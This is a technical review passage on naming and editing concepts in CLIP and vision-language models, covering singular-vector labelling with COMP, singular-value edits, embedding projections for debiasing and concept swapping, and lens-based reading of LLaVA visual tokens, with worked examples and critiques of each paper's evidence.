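The candidate words come from ConceptNet 5.5, a multilingual network of general knowledge with 1.35 million concepts, hundreds of times as many as TextSpan's pool. The simplest way to name a vector is *top-k*, which takes the $k$ concepts with the highest cosine similarity to it. Earlier work on the singular vectors of language models also used nearest neighbours. But a vector for "a red apple" might be named only "apple" or only "red" if the pool lacks the full phrase.

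Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit (NNOMP) instead builds a weighted sum of concepts, much as *Head Pursuit* does. In each round, it adds the concept that best matches the remainder, which is the part of the vector the sum still misses, then refits all the weights while keeping them non-negative. It stops at $K$ concepts. The sum fits the vector well, but the concepts can be unrelated to each other because each new one only has to match the remainder.

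Gentile and colleagues' own algorithm, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), adds a reward for resembling the concepts already chosen. If $r$ is the remainder and $S$ the set of chosen concepts, a candidate $\gamma$ scores

$$\mathrm{score}(\gamma) = \langle r, \gamma \rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \langle \gamma, s \rangle$$

The second term is zero in the first round, when nothing has been chosen. With $\lambda = 0$, COMP is the same as NNOMP.

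In an invented three-dimensional example, let the singular vector be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "red" be (1, 0, 0). All three methods choose "red" first, with a similarity of 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times "red" leaves (0, 0.6, 0). The candidates for second place, with $\lambda = 0.3$, are:

| Candidate | Vector | Match with the singular vector | Match with the remainder | Similarity to "red" | COMP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
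| "scarlet" | (0.99, 0, 0.14) | 0.79 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| "ruby" | (0.8, 0.24, 0.55) | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| "telephone" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

Top-k picks "scarlet", NNOMP picks "telephone" and COMP picks "ruby". With the best weights, "red" and "scarlet" together reach a cosine of 0.80 with the singular vector, no better than "red" alone. "Red" and "ruby" reach 0.84, and "red" and "telephone" reach 0.88. COMP gives up some accuracy for a list that is easier to read. If $\lambda$ were below 0.27, COMP would pick "telephone", as NNOMP does.

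The example also shows the risk of COMP omitting a real meaning, since the vector may in fact carry something to do with telephones, which only NNOMP's list includes. A coherent list from COMP may mean that the vector has a single meaning, or only that COMP left out the words for a second one.

Gentile and colleagues mostly used $\lambda = 0.3$ and five concepts per vector. These are some of the lists for right singular vectors, with the weights rounded:

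| Head and vector | Concepts |
|---|---|
| L23.H8, first | pink red (0.31), red telephone (0.16), red and white factors (0.15), scarlet reds (0.15), red background (0.14) |
| L21.H11, fourth | ocean beach (0.13), surf culture (0.12), sandiego (0.11), catalina island (0.11), southern california (0.02) |
| L20.H4, first | two girls (0.21), doublepack (0.21), two combatants (0.19), comedy duos (0.17), two credit cards (0.16) |
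| L23.H0, fourth | comforting drink (0.25), paramount titles (0.20), steel wines (0.20), stainless iron (0.18) |

SITH and TextSpan both identify L21.H11 as a location head, and SITH also finds a direction for the Californian coast within it. In the last list, the vectors for L23.H0 mostly represent materials, but the fourth mixes steel with drinks, even though COMP favours related words.

In L23.H8, each of the five strongest pairs reads one colour or mixture of colours and writes another, such as orange to purple and yellow to blue. Gentile and colleagues count the two sides as agreeing because both concern colour. Taken literally, however, the first example means that an orange patch pushes the image towards purple, which is strange behaviour for a colour head.

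The lists also describe only half of what a pair does. A token with a negative component along $u_i$ makes the head write $-v_i$. COMP's weights cannot be negative, so its list for $v_i$ doesn't describe $-v_i$. Words with the opposite meaning may not describe it either, since Bhalla and colleagues found that antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP.

### How well the names fit

To measure fidelity, Gentile and colleagues turned each weighted sum of words back into a vector in the residual stream and computed its cosine similarity to the original singular vector. To measure coherence, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to rate each list from 1 (unrelated concepts) to 5 (one clear theme). They tried lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 concepts.

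Top-k produced coherent lists with low fidelity, and adding more concepts barely raised the fidelity. NNOMP had high fidelity but low coherence, even with five concepts. According to Gentile and colleagues, COMP did nearly as well as the better method on each measure and gave the best balance in all four layers. Its coherence is partly a result of its design, since COMP selects words with similar embeddings and the judge rates lists of similar words higher. The conference abstract of *From Weights to Concepts* calls the explanations "monosemantic", or having a single meaning. The ratings support that claim only for the lists, not the vectors.

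Fidelity scores are modest, even for lists of 50 concepts. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* plots their averages over the last four layers on a scale that ends at 0.6. At a cosine of 0.6, the words account for only 36% of a vector's squared length. ConceptNet gave higher fidelity than TextSpan's descriptions, SpLiCE's 15,000 concepts or WordNet's 153,000, whichever method chose the words. Gentile and colleagues credit ConceptNet's finer distinctions, such as "cherry red" and "scarlet red". SpLiCE's filter for near-duplicates could remove one of those two. The size of the pool probably helps too, regardless of what its words mean.

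Some of the shortfall comes from the measurement rather than the words. CLIP's projection reduces 1,024 numbers to 768, so reversing it cannot recover everything. Gentile and colleagues also do not reverse the final normalisation, because attempting it gave worse results. Both scores are lower in earlier layers. The researchers suggest that these layers may represent simpler features that ConceptNet has few words for, and that the final projection may suit their vectors less well. Left singular vectors also have slightly lower fidelity than right ones, which fits the second explanation, since a head receives its input before its own layer has added anything.

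Gentile and colleagues argue that what their reconstructions from words miss has little to do with meaning, as Bhalla and colleagues had argued about SpLiCE. As evidence, Gentile and colleagues replaced the singular vectors of the last layer with these reconstructions and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and on datasets of cars, flowers and pets. Accuracy was only slightly lower than in the intact model. They also compared the results with a model in which they had set every head in the layer to zero.

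This shows that the reconstructions keep the information these four classification tasks need from one layer, but not that the words are the right ones. A stricter comparison would use equally faithful reconstructions from unrelated words, since those might also work for classification. The test also changed only one layer, so the other three layers of heads could still supply much of the information.

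In another test, Gentile and colleagues searched CC12M for the images whose class token, at the vector's layer, was most similar to each singular vector. They gave the top four images and the vector's word list to a multimodal language model, which rated their agreement as 0, 1 or 2. Agreement was high in all four layers and highest in the last. TextSpan scored lower on the same test, both with its own descriptions and with ConceptNet, so ConceptNet's larger pool does not alone explain the improvement.

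This is better evidence than the coherence ratings, because COMP did not use the images to choose its words. But the rating is lenient. The model is instructed to "be imaginative" and accept symbolic or metaphorical links, and two images that share one listed theme are enough for full marks. Rating the same images against the lists of other vectors would show how much this leniency raises the scores. The class token also contains what every earlier layer added, so a match shows what the direction means in the model, but not that this head added it to the token.

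### Editing singular values

Once a vector has a name, the edit consists of changing one number. Multiplying $\sigma_i$ by a factor $\alpha_i$ multiplies everything the head writes along $v_i$ by the same factor:

$$W'_{VO} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \alpha_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

A factor of 0 removes the direction, a factor between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a factor above 1 strengthens it. The calculation needs no gradients, so the edit requires no training. *CLIP-SVD (Koleilat et al., 2026)* does use training, but it fine-tunes only 0.04% of the model's parameters, through its singular values.

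Reading 4,096 word lists by hand would be difficult, so Gentile and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to select the vectors. To remove backgrounds, they had it rate from 1 to 5 how clearly each list refers to an outdoor location, then set the singular value to zero for every vector that scored 3 or more. The example of a 3 in the instructions is "mountain peak", "hiker" and "hiking boots", so a threshold this low can also remove directions that partly represent people and objects.

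For unsafe content, the model rated how strongly each list related to subjects such as violence or sex. Vectors that scored 4 or 5 had their singular value set to 0. Those that scored 3 had it set to −1, which makes the head write the opposite direction, so the less clearly unsafe vectors were changed more drastically. The strength of the reversed contribution is also arbitrary, because the −1 doesn't depend on the original singular value. If that value was 0.5, the reversed contribution is twice as strong as the original, and if it was 3, a third as strong.

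To adapt CLIP to a classification task, Gentile and colleagues used a formula in place of the language model. They first ran COMP on the embedding of each class name, with the class names themselves removed from the pool, to collect a set of relevant concepts. If a vector's list contains concepts $\gamma_k$ with weights $w_k$, its relevance $R$ and its factor $\alpha$ are

$$R = \sum_k w_k \max_{\gamma \in \text{task}} \cos(\gamma_k, \gamma), \qquad \alpha = \max(0.8,\; R + \tau)$$

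where $\tau$ is a constant. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.7 and a list has two concepts, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, whose closest task concepts have cosines of 0.9 and 0.5. Then $R$ is 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37, and the singular value rises by 7%. A vector with an $R$ of 0.05 would get a factor of 0.75, which the formula raises to 0.8. Vectors that the words fit poorly tend to have small weights, so the formula may weaken them even if they are useful for the task.

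GPT-5-mini rated how coherent the lists were and how well they matched images, and it also chose what to remove. If it misreads a kind of list, it can make the same mistake at each stage, and the error wouldn't show up in its ratings. Benchmark accuracy after the edits is a more independent check, since the benchmark's labels don't depend on GPT-5-mini's judgments. On Waterbirds, removing the background vectors improved accuracy more than removing whole heads chosen with TextSpan.

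Changing one singular value doesn't affect the other 63 terms of the head's matrix, so the edit is more precise than deleting the head. But other parts of the model can still write the concept. In L23.H8, the third right vector is named for blue and the fifth for a mixture of yellow and blue, so setting the third singular value to zero would still let the head write some blue through the fifth. Other heads may write blue too. Like fine-tuning, the edit affects every image the model processes afterward.

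## Removing and replacing a concept in an image embedding

Unlike SITH's changes to a head's weights, an edit to the finished embedding affects one image at a time and doesn't require access to the model's layers. Most methods that do this use one of four operations:

| Operation | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Project the concept out | $x' = x - Px$ | a concept direction or subspace |
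| Delete the concept's weight | $x' = x - w_k c_k$ | a decomposition $x = \sum_i w_i c_i + r$ |
| Add a text difference | $x' = x + \lambda\,(t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}})$ | two phrases and a strength $\lambda$ |
| Swap the concept's part | $x' = x - Px + Py$ | a concept subspace and a second image $y$ |

Here $x$ is the image embedding and $P$ is the projection onto the concept's direction or subspace. In the decomposition, $c_k$ is the concept's word vector, $w_k$ is its weight, and $r$ is the *residual*, what remains of the embedding after subtracting the weighted word vectors. Most methods rescale the edited embedding to length 1.

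### Overlapping words

In an invented three-dimensional example, suppose "bird" is (1, 0, 0), "water" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the image is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). The image is then 0.12 times "bird" plus 0.8 times "water", plus a residual of (0, 0, 0.48).

| | Cosine with "bird" | Cosine with "water" |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| "Water" projected out | 0.16 | 0 |
| "Water" weight deleted, residual kept | 0.24 | 0.15 |
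| "Water" weight deleted, residual dropped | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Projection and deletion both subtract a multiple of the "water" vector (0.872 for projection and 0.8 for deletion). Subtracting $c$ times "water" lowers the image's dot product with "water" by $c$ and its dot product with "bird" by $0.6c$, because the two words have a cosine of 0.6. Any multiple that reduces the image's match with "water" therefore also reduces its match with "bird".

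Projection removes all similarity to "water", including the 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.072 that comes from the bird. Deletion leaves that 0.072 in place, and rescaling the shortened vector raises it to 0.15. If the vectors for the two words were at right angles, both edits would give the same result.

The last row of the table shows the operation Bhalla and colleagues used to remove glasses from faces, because SpLiCE rebuilds an embedding from its words alone. In this example, the edited embedding becomes identical to "bird" and loses everything the two words did not describe.

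Projecting out the difference between two words can avoid the trade-off. Let "land" be (0.6, −0.8, 0), which overlaps with "bird" as much as "water" does. "Water" minus "land" is then (0, 1.6, 0), which is at right angles to "bird". Projecting this direction out of the image embedding gives (0.6, 0, 0.48), which has a cosine of 0.78 with "bird" and 0.47 with both "water" and "land". The embedding still resembles both backgrounds, but equally, so a classifier can no longer rely on which one the photograph shows. In CLIP, two words rarely overlap equally with a third, so the background can't be separated from the bird as cleanly.

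### Projecting out gender

In *CLIP-Lite*, Shrivastava, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) used differences of this kind to remove gender from image embeddings. They trained CLIP-Lite, a model similar to CLIP, on 118,000 captioned images. They put word pairs such as "man" and "woman" into identical sentences, embedded the sentences, and used PCA to find the directions that separate the paired sentences. They then took each image embedding and subtracted its projection onto those directions.

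To test the edit, they took ten male and ten female sentences and found the ten photographs of men and the ten of women that best matched each one. These are the average match scores:

| | Photographs of men | Photographs of women |
|---|---|---|
| Male sentences, before | 0.085 | 0.057 |
| Male sentences, after | 0.069 | 0.067 |
| Female sentences, before | 0.042 | 0.089 |
| Female sentences, after | 0.068 | 0.062 |

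The gap between men and women almost disappears, but the test sentences came from the same set that defined the gender directions, so removing those directions almost guarantees that paired sentences score alike. The embedding could still contain gender information elsewhere, and training a new classifier on the edited embeddings would test this better.

Research on word embeddings suggests that this type of edit leaves some information about the concept behind. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) rejects the edit because earlier researchers had found gender bias in the distances between supposedly neutral words. For example, stereotypically female jobs can remain close to one another after the gender direction is removed. The paper also objects that deleting the CLIP dimensions most associated with gender loses a lot of other information.

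### Calibrating a projection

A classifier compares images with captions, so one can also edit the captions. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, took this approach. For an ordinary projection, the two edits change the dot product in the same way, because $(P_0 z)^\top x = z^\top (P_0 x)$ for a caption $z$ and an image $x$. If the columns of $A$ are the embeddings of prompts that describe the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", the projection that removes them is

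$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

A few prompts may describe an attribute badly, so Chuang and colleagues adjust the projection with pairs of captions that should become identical after the edit, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". They look for a matrix that stays close to $P_0$ but also brings the two captions $z_i$ and $z_j$ of each pair together:

$$\min_{P}\; \lVert P - P_0 \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \lVert Pz_i - Pz_j \rVert^2$$

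where $S$ is the set of pairs. Finding the exact solution needs no gradient steps. If each column of a matrix $D$ is the difference between the two captions of a pair, the solution is

$$P^* = P_0\Big(I + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\,DD^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The second factor shrinks components along the directions in which paired captions differ, and shrinks them most where the captions differ most. For example, if $\lambda$ = 1,000 and there is a single pair whose embeddings differ by a vector of length 0.1, the factor divides the component along that vector by 1 + 1,000 × 0.1² = 11.

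Chuang and colleagues tested both versions on CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair without relying on gender. One hair caption was closer to the prompt for men (cosine similarity 0.83, versus 0.78 for women), and the other was closer to the prompt for women (0.85, versus 0.77 for men). The table gives accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender, followed by average accuracy.

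| | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 75.9% / 82.3% | 72.8% / 87.6% |
| Projection | 61.4% / 86.4% | 71.1% / 87.0% |
| Calibrated projection | 82.2% / 84.4% | 76.1% / 86.2% |

Plain projection lowered worst-group accuracy in both models, although the ResNet-50 figures may be wrong because the same pair of figures appears in the results for another model and dataset, possibly through a copying error. Calibration improved worst-group accuracy in both. One likely problem is that plain projection removes everything in the two gender prompts, including what they share, such as the fact that both describe a person. The calibration step uses only differences between captions, and it also did well on CelebA without the projection.

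Chuang and colleagues also searched a set of face photographs with neutral prompts such as "a photo of a smart person" and measured how far the top 1,000 results were from an even balance of gender and race. In ViT-B/32, calibration reduced the gender imbalance from 0.206 to 0.102 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to the more common gender's share falling from about 61% to 55%. In ViT-L/14, the gender imbalance barely changed, from 0.206 to 0.200, but the racial imbalance fell from 0.768 to 0.461.

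The same calculation had a modest effect on generated pictures. For 20 professions that were not used to compute the matrix, the imbalance measure for gender in Stable Diffusion's images fell from 0.412 to 0.354. With two genders, this means the more common one fell from about 79% of the pictures to 75%. Human annotators found a somewhat larger change, from about 83% to 76%.

### Letting a language model choose what to remove

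Chuang and colleagues had to name the unwanted attribute themselves. In *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a language model to name it. Their method, RoboShot, prompts the model for misleading differences between the classes and for true ones. For waterbirds and landbirds, the misleading pair might be "water background" and "land background", and the true pair "long beak" and "short beak". RoboShot embeds each pair and subtracts one embedding from the other to get a direction.

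For each harmful direction $v$ and each helpful direction $u$, it then edits the image embedding:

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\langle x, v\rangle}{\langle v, v\rangle}\,v, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{\langle x, u\rangle}{\langle u, u\rangle}\,u$$

The first step removes the component along $v$, and the second doubles the component along $u$. Adila and colleagues prove that, under their model of the errors and with perfect directions, the harmful concept's coefficient falls to zero on average and the helpful concept's coefficient doubles. Noise in the directions weakens both effects.

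They also tested the two steps separately on CelebA, PACS and VLCS. CelebA again involves hair colour, PACS mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines several photograph collections. The table gives worst-group accuracy for CLIP ViT-L-14.

| | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 74.3% | 79.8% | 4.2% |
| Removal only | 82.8% | 79.8% | 6.8% |
| Boosting only | 73.1% | 83.8% | 8.9% |
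| Both | 82.6% | 83.9% | 12.6% |

Removal produces all of the gain on CelebA, while boosting produces almost all of it on PACS. A user who doesn't know which one a dataset needs can apply both with little downside. On VLCS, however, the model could still barely recognise images from the worst group.

RoboShot's results depend heavily on the language model's suggestions. With CLIP ViT-B-32 on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.7% to 80.5% with ChatGPT and 82.0% with LLaMA, but fell to 68.2% with Flan-T5. On PACS, only ChatGPT's suggestions helped, out of four models. These figures contradict Adila and colleagues' claim that RoboShot still beats the unedited model with weaker language models.

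### Removing what the text predicts

The methods so far assume that a direction found in text is also the right one to remove from images. *Scendi Score* (2024) uses the Schur complement, a standard formula in matrix algebra, which does not require this. Let $\Sigma_{II}$ be the covariance of a set of image embeddings, $\Sigma_{TT}$ that of the matching text embeddings, and $\Sigma_{IT}$ the covariance between the two, with $\Sigma_{TI}$ its transpose. The Schur complement is

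$$\Sigma_{II} - \Sigma_{IT}\,\Sigma_{TT}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{TI}$$

It describes the variation among images that remains after subtracting whatever a linear formula can predict from the text. For a single centred image embedding $x$ with text embedding $t$, the corresponding edit is

$$x' = x - \Sigma_{IT}\,\Sigma_{TT}^{-1}\,t$$

The matrix in front of $t$ translates a text direction into an image direction, so "cat" can have different directions in text and images, as in SCoCCA. Computing the matrix requires paired images and texts. For a given text, the edit subtracts the same vector from every image, whether the cat fills the picture or sits in a corner, whereas projection subtracts more from an image that contains more of the concept.

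*Scendi Score* tests the edit on generated pictures that each contain two main concepts. After one was removed, the embeddings clustered by the other. It also compares edited embeddings with those of real ImageNet photographs. This is a better test than comparing them with captions, because an edit defined by text changes caption scores almost automatically. But pictures with only two main concepts are easy cases, and photographs of busy scenes would test whether the edit preserves everything else.

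### Adding a text difference

Couairon and colleagues built the SIMAT benchmark in 2021 to test replacing one concept in an image with another. *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022) describes it as having about 6,000 images and 18,000 queries, each of which changes one word. For example, a query might start with a photograph of a man riding a horse and change "man" to "woman". The method adds the embedding of "woman" minus that of "man" to the photograph's embedding, then retrieves the closest image. A separate vision-language model, OSCAR, helps score the result so that CLIP isn't used to evaluate edits made with its own embeddings.

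*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) used the benchmark to compare fine-tuned versions of CLIP, with the strength $\lambda$ set to 1. Fine-tuning with CLIP's usual loss gave a score of 36.02. Adding terms that spread the embeddings out and bring matching images and texts closer together raised it to 42.47. Subtracting one text embedding from another cancels any constant offset, so the gain may come from text and image differences pointing in more similar directions.

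A language model can also turn the edited vector into words. *ZeroCap* (2021) adds and subtracts CLIP embeddings and uses the result to guide a language model as it generates a caption. For example, subtracting one photograph's embedding from another's can produce a phrase that describes the relationship between them. The caption can reveal a change that the nearest image in a collection might not show. But the language model also shapes the caption, so a fluent phrase doesn't prove that the vector contains the whole idea.

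### Choosing the strength

The value of $\lambda$ matters as much as the direction. In the bird example, replacing "water" with "land" gives these cosines:

| $\lambda$ | "bird" | "water" | "land" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.87 | −0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.87 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | −0.44 | 0.93 |

At 0.4 the edit is half finished. At 0.8 the two backgrounds have swapped scores and the bird's score is unaffected. At 1.2 the match with "land" improves only slightly, and the bird's score drops.

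The right strength here, 0.8, is the weight of "water" in the original decomposition. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Lancet*, use this idea to set the strength separately for each image. They edit the text embedding or the score inside a diffusion model instead of a CLIP image embedding, but the arithmetic is the same. A vision-language model lists the concepts in the picture and its caption, and the method writes the vector as a sparse weighted sum of those concepts plus a residual. It then puts the new concept's vector in place of the old one and keeps the weight and the residual:

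$$v' = v + w_{\text{old}}\,(d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}})$$

Each concept vector $d$ is the average embedding of about 30 short texts that a language model wrote about the concept. To remove a concept, the method replaces its vector with the embedding of an empty sentence. To add a concept, the method replaces a counterpart that the vision-language model generates. For example, it adds "rusty" to a picture of a bicycle by replacing "normal" with "rusty".

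Luo and colleagues compared this with ordinary vector addition in two image editors. In the table, background change measures how different the area outside the edit looks, multiplied by 1,000. Target match is the CLIP similarity between the edited area and the new text.

| Editor | Strength | Background change | Target match |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2P-Zero | Vector addition | 142.4 | 20.81 |
| P2P-Zero | Concept Lancet | 68.4 | 21.13 |
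| InfEdit (text embedding) | Vector addition | 56.7 | 22.04 |
| InfEdit (text embedding) | Concept Lancet | 55.1 | 22.12 |

Concept Lancet halved the background change in P2P-Zero but made almost no difference in InfEdit's text embeddings. The benefit therefore depends on how far off the original editor's edit strength was. Longer concept lists also helped in P2P-Zero, because the background is less likely to be counted in the wrong concept's weight when the list includes concepts that describe it.

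Concept Lancet chose a strength of 0.586 for adding "green" to one apple and 0.695 for a rose. In a series of edited apples, the colour was visible at 0.6, a brown patch appeared at 0.9, and by 1.5 the object no longer looked like an apple. In the text-embedding version, the vector comes from the image's caption, so the weight reflects how strongly the caption expresses a concept and only indirectly how much of the picture the concept occupies.

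### Swapping in a part of another image

A text difference can specify "striped", but not the particular stripes on a given shirt. Dorfman, Cohen-Bar and colleagues (2025), in *IP-Composer*, use text to say which kind of property to replace and a second image to supply the replacement. For "pattern", a language model writes 150 descriptions of different patterns, or 500 for concepts that need a larger subspace. CLIP embeds them, and singular value decomposition finds the directions they mainly occupy. The method then removes the reference image's part in that subspace and adds the second image's part:

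$$e_{\text{comp}} = e_{\text{ref}} - P_c\,e_{\text{ref}} + P_c\,e_c$$

Wang and colleagues' Concept Algebra has the same form, but it edits a diffusion model's scores and takes the replacement from a prompt. IP-Composer passes the combined CLIP embedding to an image generator through IP-Adapter, an existing add-on.

The number of directions determines how much the edit replaces. Dorfman and colleagues used 30 for properties that vary little, such as outfits, and 120 for patterns. Too few would leave some of the old pattern behind, and too many would bring over other properties of the second image. Replacing more concepts at once also eventually brings over unwanted properties, because the concepts' subspaces have to fit into the same embedding.

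Defining the subspace with text worked better than defining it with images. When Dorfman and colleagues generated pictures from the same language-model descriptions and used the pictures' embeddings instead, the subspace captured more unwanted properties. The picture generator had added backgrounds that no description mentioned, and these varied enough to take up some of the subspace's main directions.

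The same precision can cause an edit to omit something the user wanted. A subspace built from names of outfits, such as "dress" and "tuxedo", transferred the type of clothing but not its colour. Using descriptions such as "red dress" transferred the colour too. In another edit, combining a zebra's body with a leopard's pattern often produced an animal with a giraffe's head.

Thirty-five people compared IP-Composer's images with those of other methods, giving 560 responses, and generally preferred IP-Composer's. The other main evaluation used CLIP similarity, so it is a less independent test of a method that edits CLIP embeddings. One competing method, pOps, needs about 50,000 training examples for each kind of edit.

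Generated pictures make an edit easy to see, but they don't show exactly what the edited embedding contains. If the embedding specifies only an animal's body shape and coat, the generator fills in the rest from what it learned in training. The giraffe's head could have come from the combined embedding or from the generator, and Dorfman and colleagues leave the cause open. IP-Adapter also fails to reproduce fine details such as a person's exact identity, so a detail missing from the picture may still be in the embedding. Retrieving real photographs with the edited vector would avoid these problems, but only if the collection contained a suitable match.

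### What training adds

Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations*, a paper from July 2026, train a network to do a related job. The user types the name of an attribute, such as "color" or "camera angle", and the network turns its text embedding into a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$. These transform any image embedding $v$:

$$v' = Wv + b$$

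CLIP itself does not change during training. The network learns from images labeled for each attribute to move each transformed embedding towards the original embeddings of images that share its label. For "color", the embedding of a red cube should move closer to those of other red objects, whatever their shape.

Fioresi and colleagues compared this with a training-free projection, the reverse of projecting a concept out. It takes the text embeddings of an attribute's labels, such as the names of ten colours, and keeps only the part of the image embedding that lies in their span. They tested both methods on synthetic scenes (Clevr-4), photographs of people doing things (Stanford 40) and images labelled with photographic properties (ShotBench). For retrieval, they transformed only the query image and searched for other images with the same label. For clustering, they transformed every image.

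| | Clevr-4 | Stanford 40 | ShotBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, original embeddings | 33.8 | 43.7 | 25.2 |
| Retrieval, projection | 43.8 | 49.8 | 21.4 |
| Retrieval, trained transformation | 77.0 | 86.3 | 41.0 |
| Clustering, original embeddings | 48.8 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| Clustering, projection | 60.3 | 64.9 | 32.2 |
| Clustering, trained transformation | 73.0 | 80.0 | 51.6 |

Training made a large difference, especially in retrieval. Projection can only keep directions that the label texts span, while the trained matrix can also rotate and amplify directions that separate the labels in real images. Most of the improvement came from the matrix, since learning $b$ alone, which moves every embedding by the same amount, raised the Clevr-4 retrieval score by less than two points.

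The comparison may make training-free methods look weaker than they are, because its projection uses plain label embeddings. Trager and colleagues averaged each label over several contexts and subtracted an average. Building the projection the same way would make the comparison fairer.

The labelled training images also limit what the method can do. When Fioresi and colleagues left one colour at a time out of the Clevr-4 training set, the average retrieval score for the missing colours was 58.0, compared with 22.9 for the original embeddings and 93.9 when training included every colour. Green scored 91.9 when left out, but cyan scored only 32.6, probably because the network had not learned to separate it from blue. The final network covers 19 attributes. Fioresi and colleagues leave attributes that are entirely absent from training to future work, whereas a text-defined projection needs only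 a new list of words to cover a new attribute.

The trained transformation also differs from an edit that replaces one concept, because it makes an embedding reflect mainly the chosen attribute, so that a search for "color" can ignore the object. Turning a yellow taxi into a pink one requires changing the colour while keeping the taxi, and these retrieval and clustering tests do not measure whether the transformation can do that.

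## Editing visual tokens in models that answer in words

An edit to a CLIP embedding changes one vector along directions that come from the text encoder. A model that answers in words represents an image with many visual tokens (576 in LLaVA 1.5), and its only text vectors are those for the words and word fragments in the language model's vocabulary. The model is trained to answer correctly, which doesn't require the visual tokens of a taxi to be near the vector for "taxi", so that vector may be a poor direction for an edit.

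### Reading visual tokens with lenses

Besides the output vector $\mathbf{w}_t$, which scores entry $t$ of the vocabulary as the next token, a language model has an input vector $\mathbf{e}_t$, which represents $t$ in the text that the model receives. Either can translate a visual token $\mathbf{v}$ into words. The *embedding lens* ranks the vocabulary by cosine similarity with the input vectors, and the *logit lens* ranks it by dot product with the output vectors:

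$$\text{embedding lens: } \frac{\mathbf{e}_t^\top \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_t \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{logit lens: } \mathbf{w}_t^\top \mathbf{v}$$

The lenses can rank words differently even if the two sets of vectors are the same, because a dot product depends on length as well as direction. If $\mathbf{v}$ is (2, 1), "taxi" is (1, 0) and "the" is (0, 3), the embedding lens ranks "taxi" first (cosine similarity 0.89 against 0.45), while the logit lens ranks "the" first (dot product 3 against 2).

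Both lenses also work on a visual token after some of the language model's layers have updated it, but they suit different depths. The embedding lens is the natural choice at the input, where visual tokens enter alongside the input vectors of words. The logit lens should work best near the last layer, because the model normally multiplies the output vectors only by that layer's result.

Measurements support this. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to LLaVA 1.5 with 170 photographs of large objects. At the best layer for each photograph, the lens decoded an average of 23.7% of the patches on the object as its name. That layer was usually late, averaging 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was only 6.5%. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, compared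 the lenses in several models. The embedding lens found the labelled objects more often in the early and middle layers, but it decoded only about 2% of the tokens on an object as its label at the input, and about 10% after the seventh layer.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, report much higher figures. Averaged over 15 models and all tested layers, 32% of visual tokens were interpretable with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. Their standard was more lenient, since GPT-5 judged the top five words for each token and accepted related ideas and things elsewhere in the picture. With the embedding lens, 34% to 62% of tokens were interpretable in models built on the language model OLMo, but less than 20% were in those built on Qwen2.

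Krojer and colleagues' own method reached 68%. It compares a visual token with the vectors that words have at several layers of the language model as it processes about three million captions. Visual tokens at the input most resembled text vectors from about layers 8 to 16. They therefore resemble text that the model has already partly processed, which may be why the raw word vectors match them so badly.

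A lens may find content in a visual token that the model doesn't use in its answer. It can also miss visual content that is there. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), visual tokens in late layers decoded to commas and articles, and words such as "refrigerator" appeared only after a component shared with text was removed.

### Which tokens to edit

An edit to a taxi should change the tokens that carry information about the taxi, which may not be the tokens that cover it in the image, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. Some earlier research suggested that the encoder stores global information in a few background tokens with unusually large vectors, known as *register tokens*.

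Neo and colleagues tested this with mean-ablation, replacing chosen visual tokens in LLaVA 1.5 with the average visual token from 50,000 images. They then asked the model to describe the picture or say whether an object was in it. The table shows how many of the model's correct answers became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% |
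| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% |
| Most important by a derivative-based measure | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0% |

Most of the information about an object lies in the tokens on and just around it, so an edit that stops at the outline may leave enough for the model to recognise the original. Neo and colleagues kept only pictures in which the model failed to identify the object once noise covered it. For objects that the model can guess from the scene, such as a pillow on a bed, changing the local tokens would probably have less effect. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats the ablation in three models and also finds the necessary information in the object's tokens.

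Many of the other tokens contribute little. Fan and colleagues found that around 40% of visual tokens in the models they studied are nearly the same for every image. Removing the largest group of these from LLaVA 1.5 raised its average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

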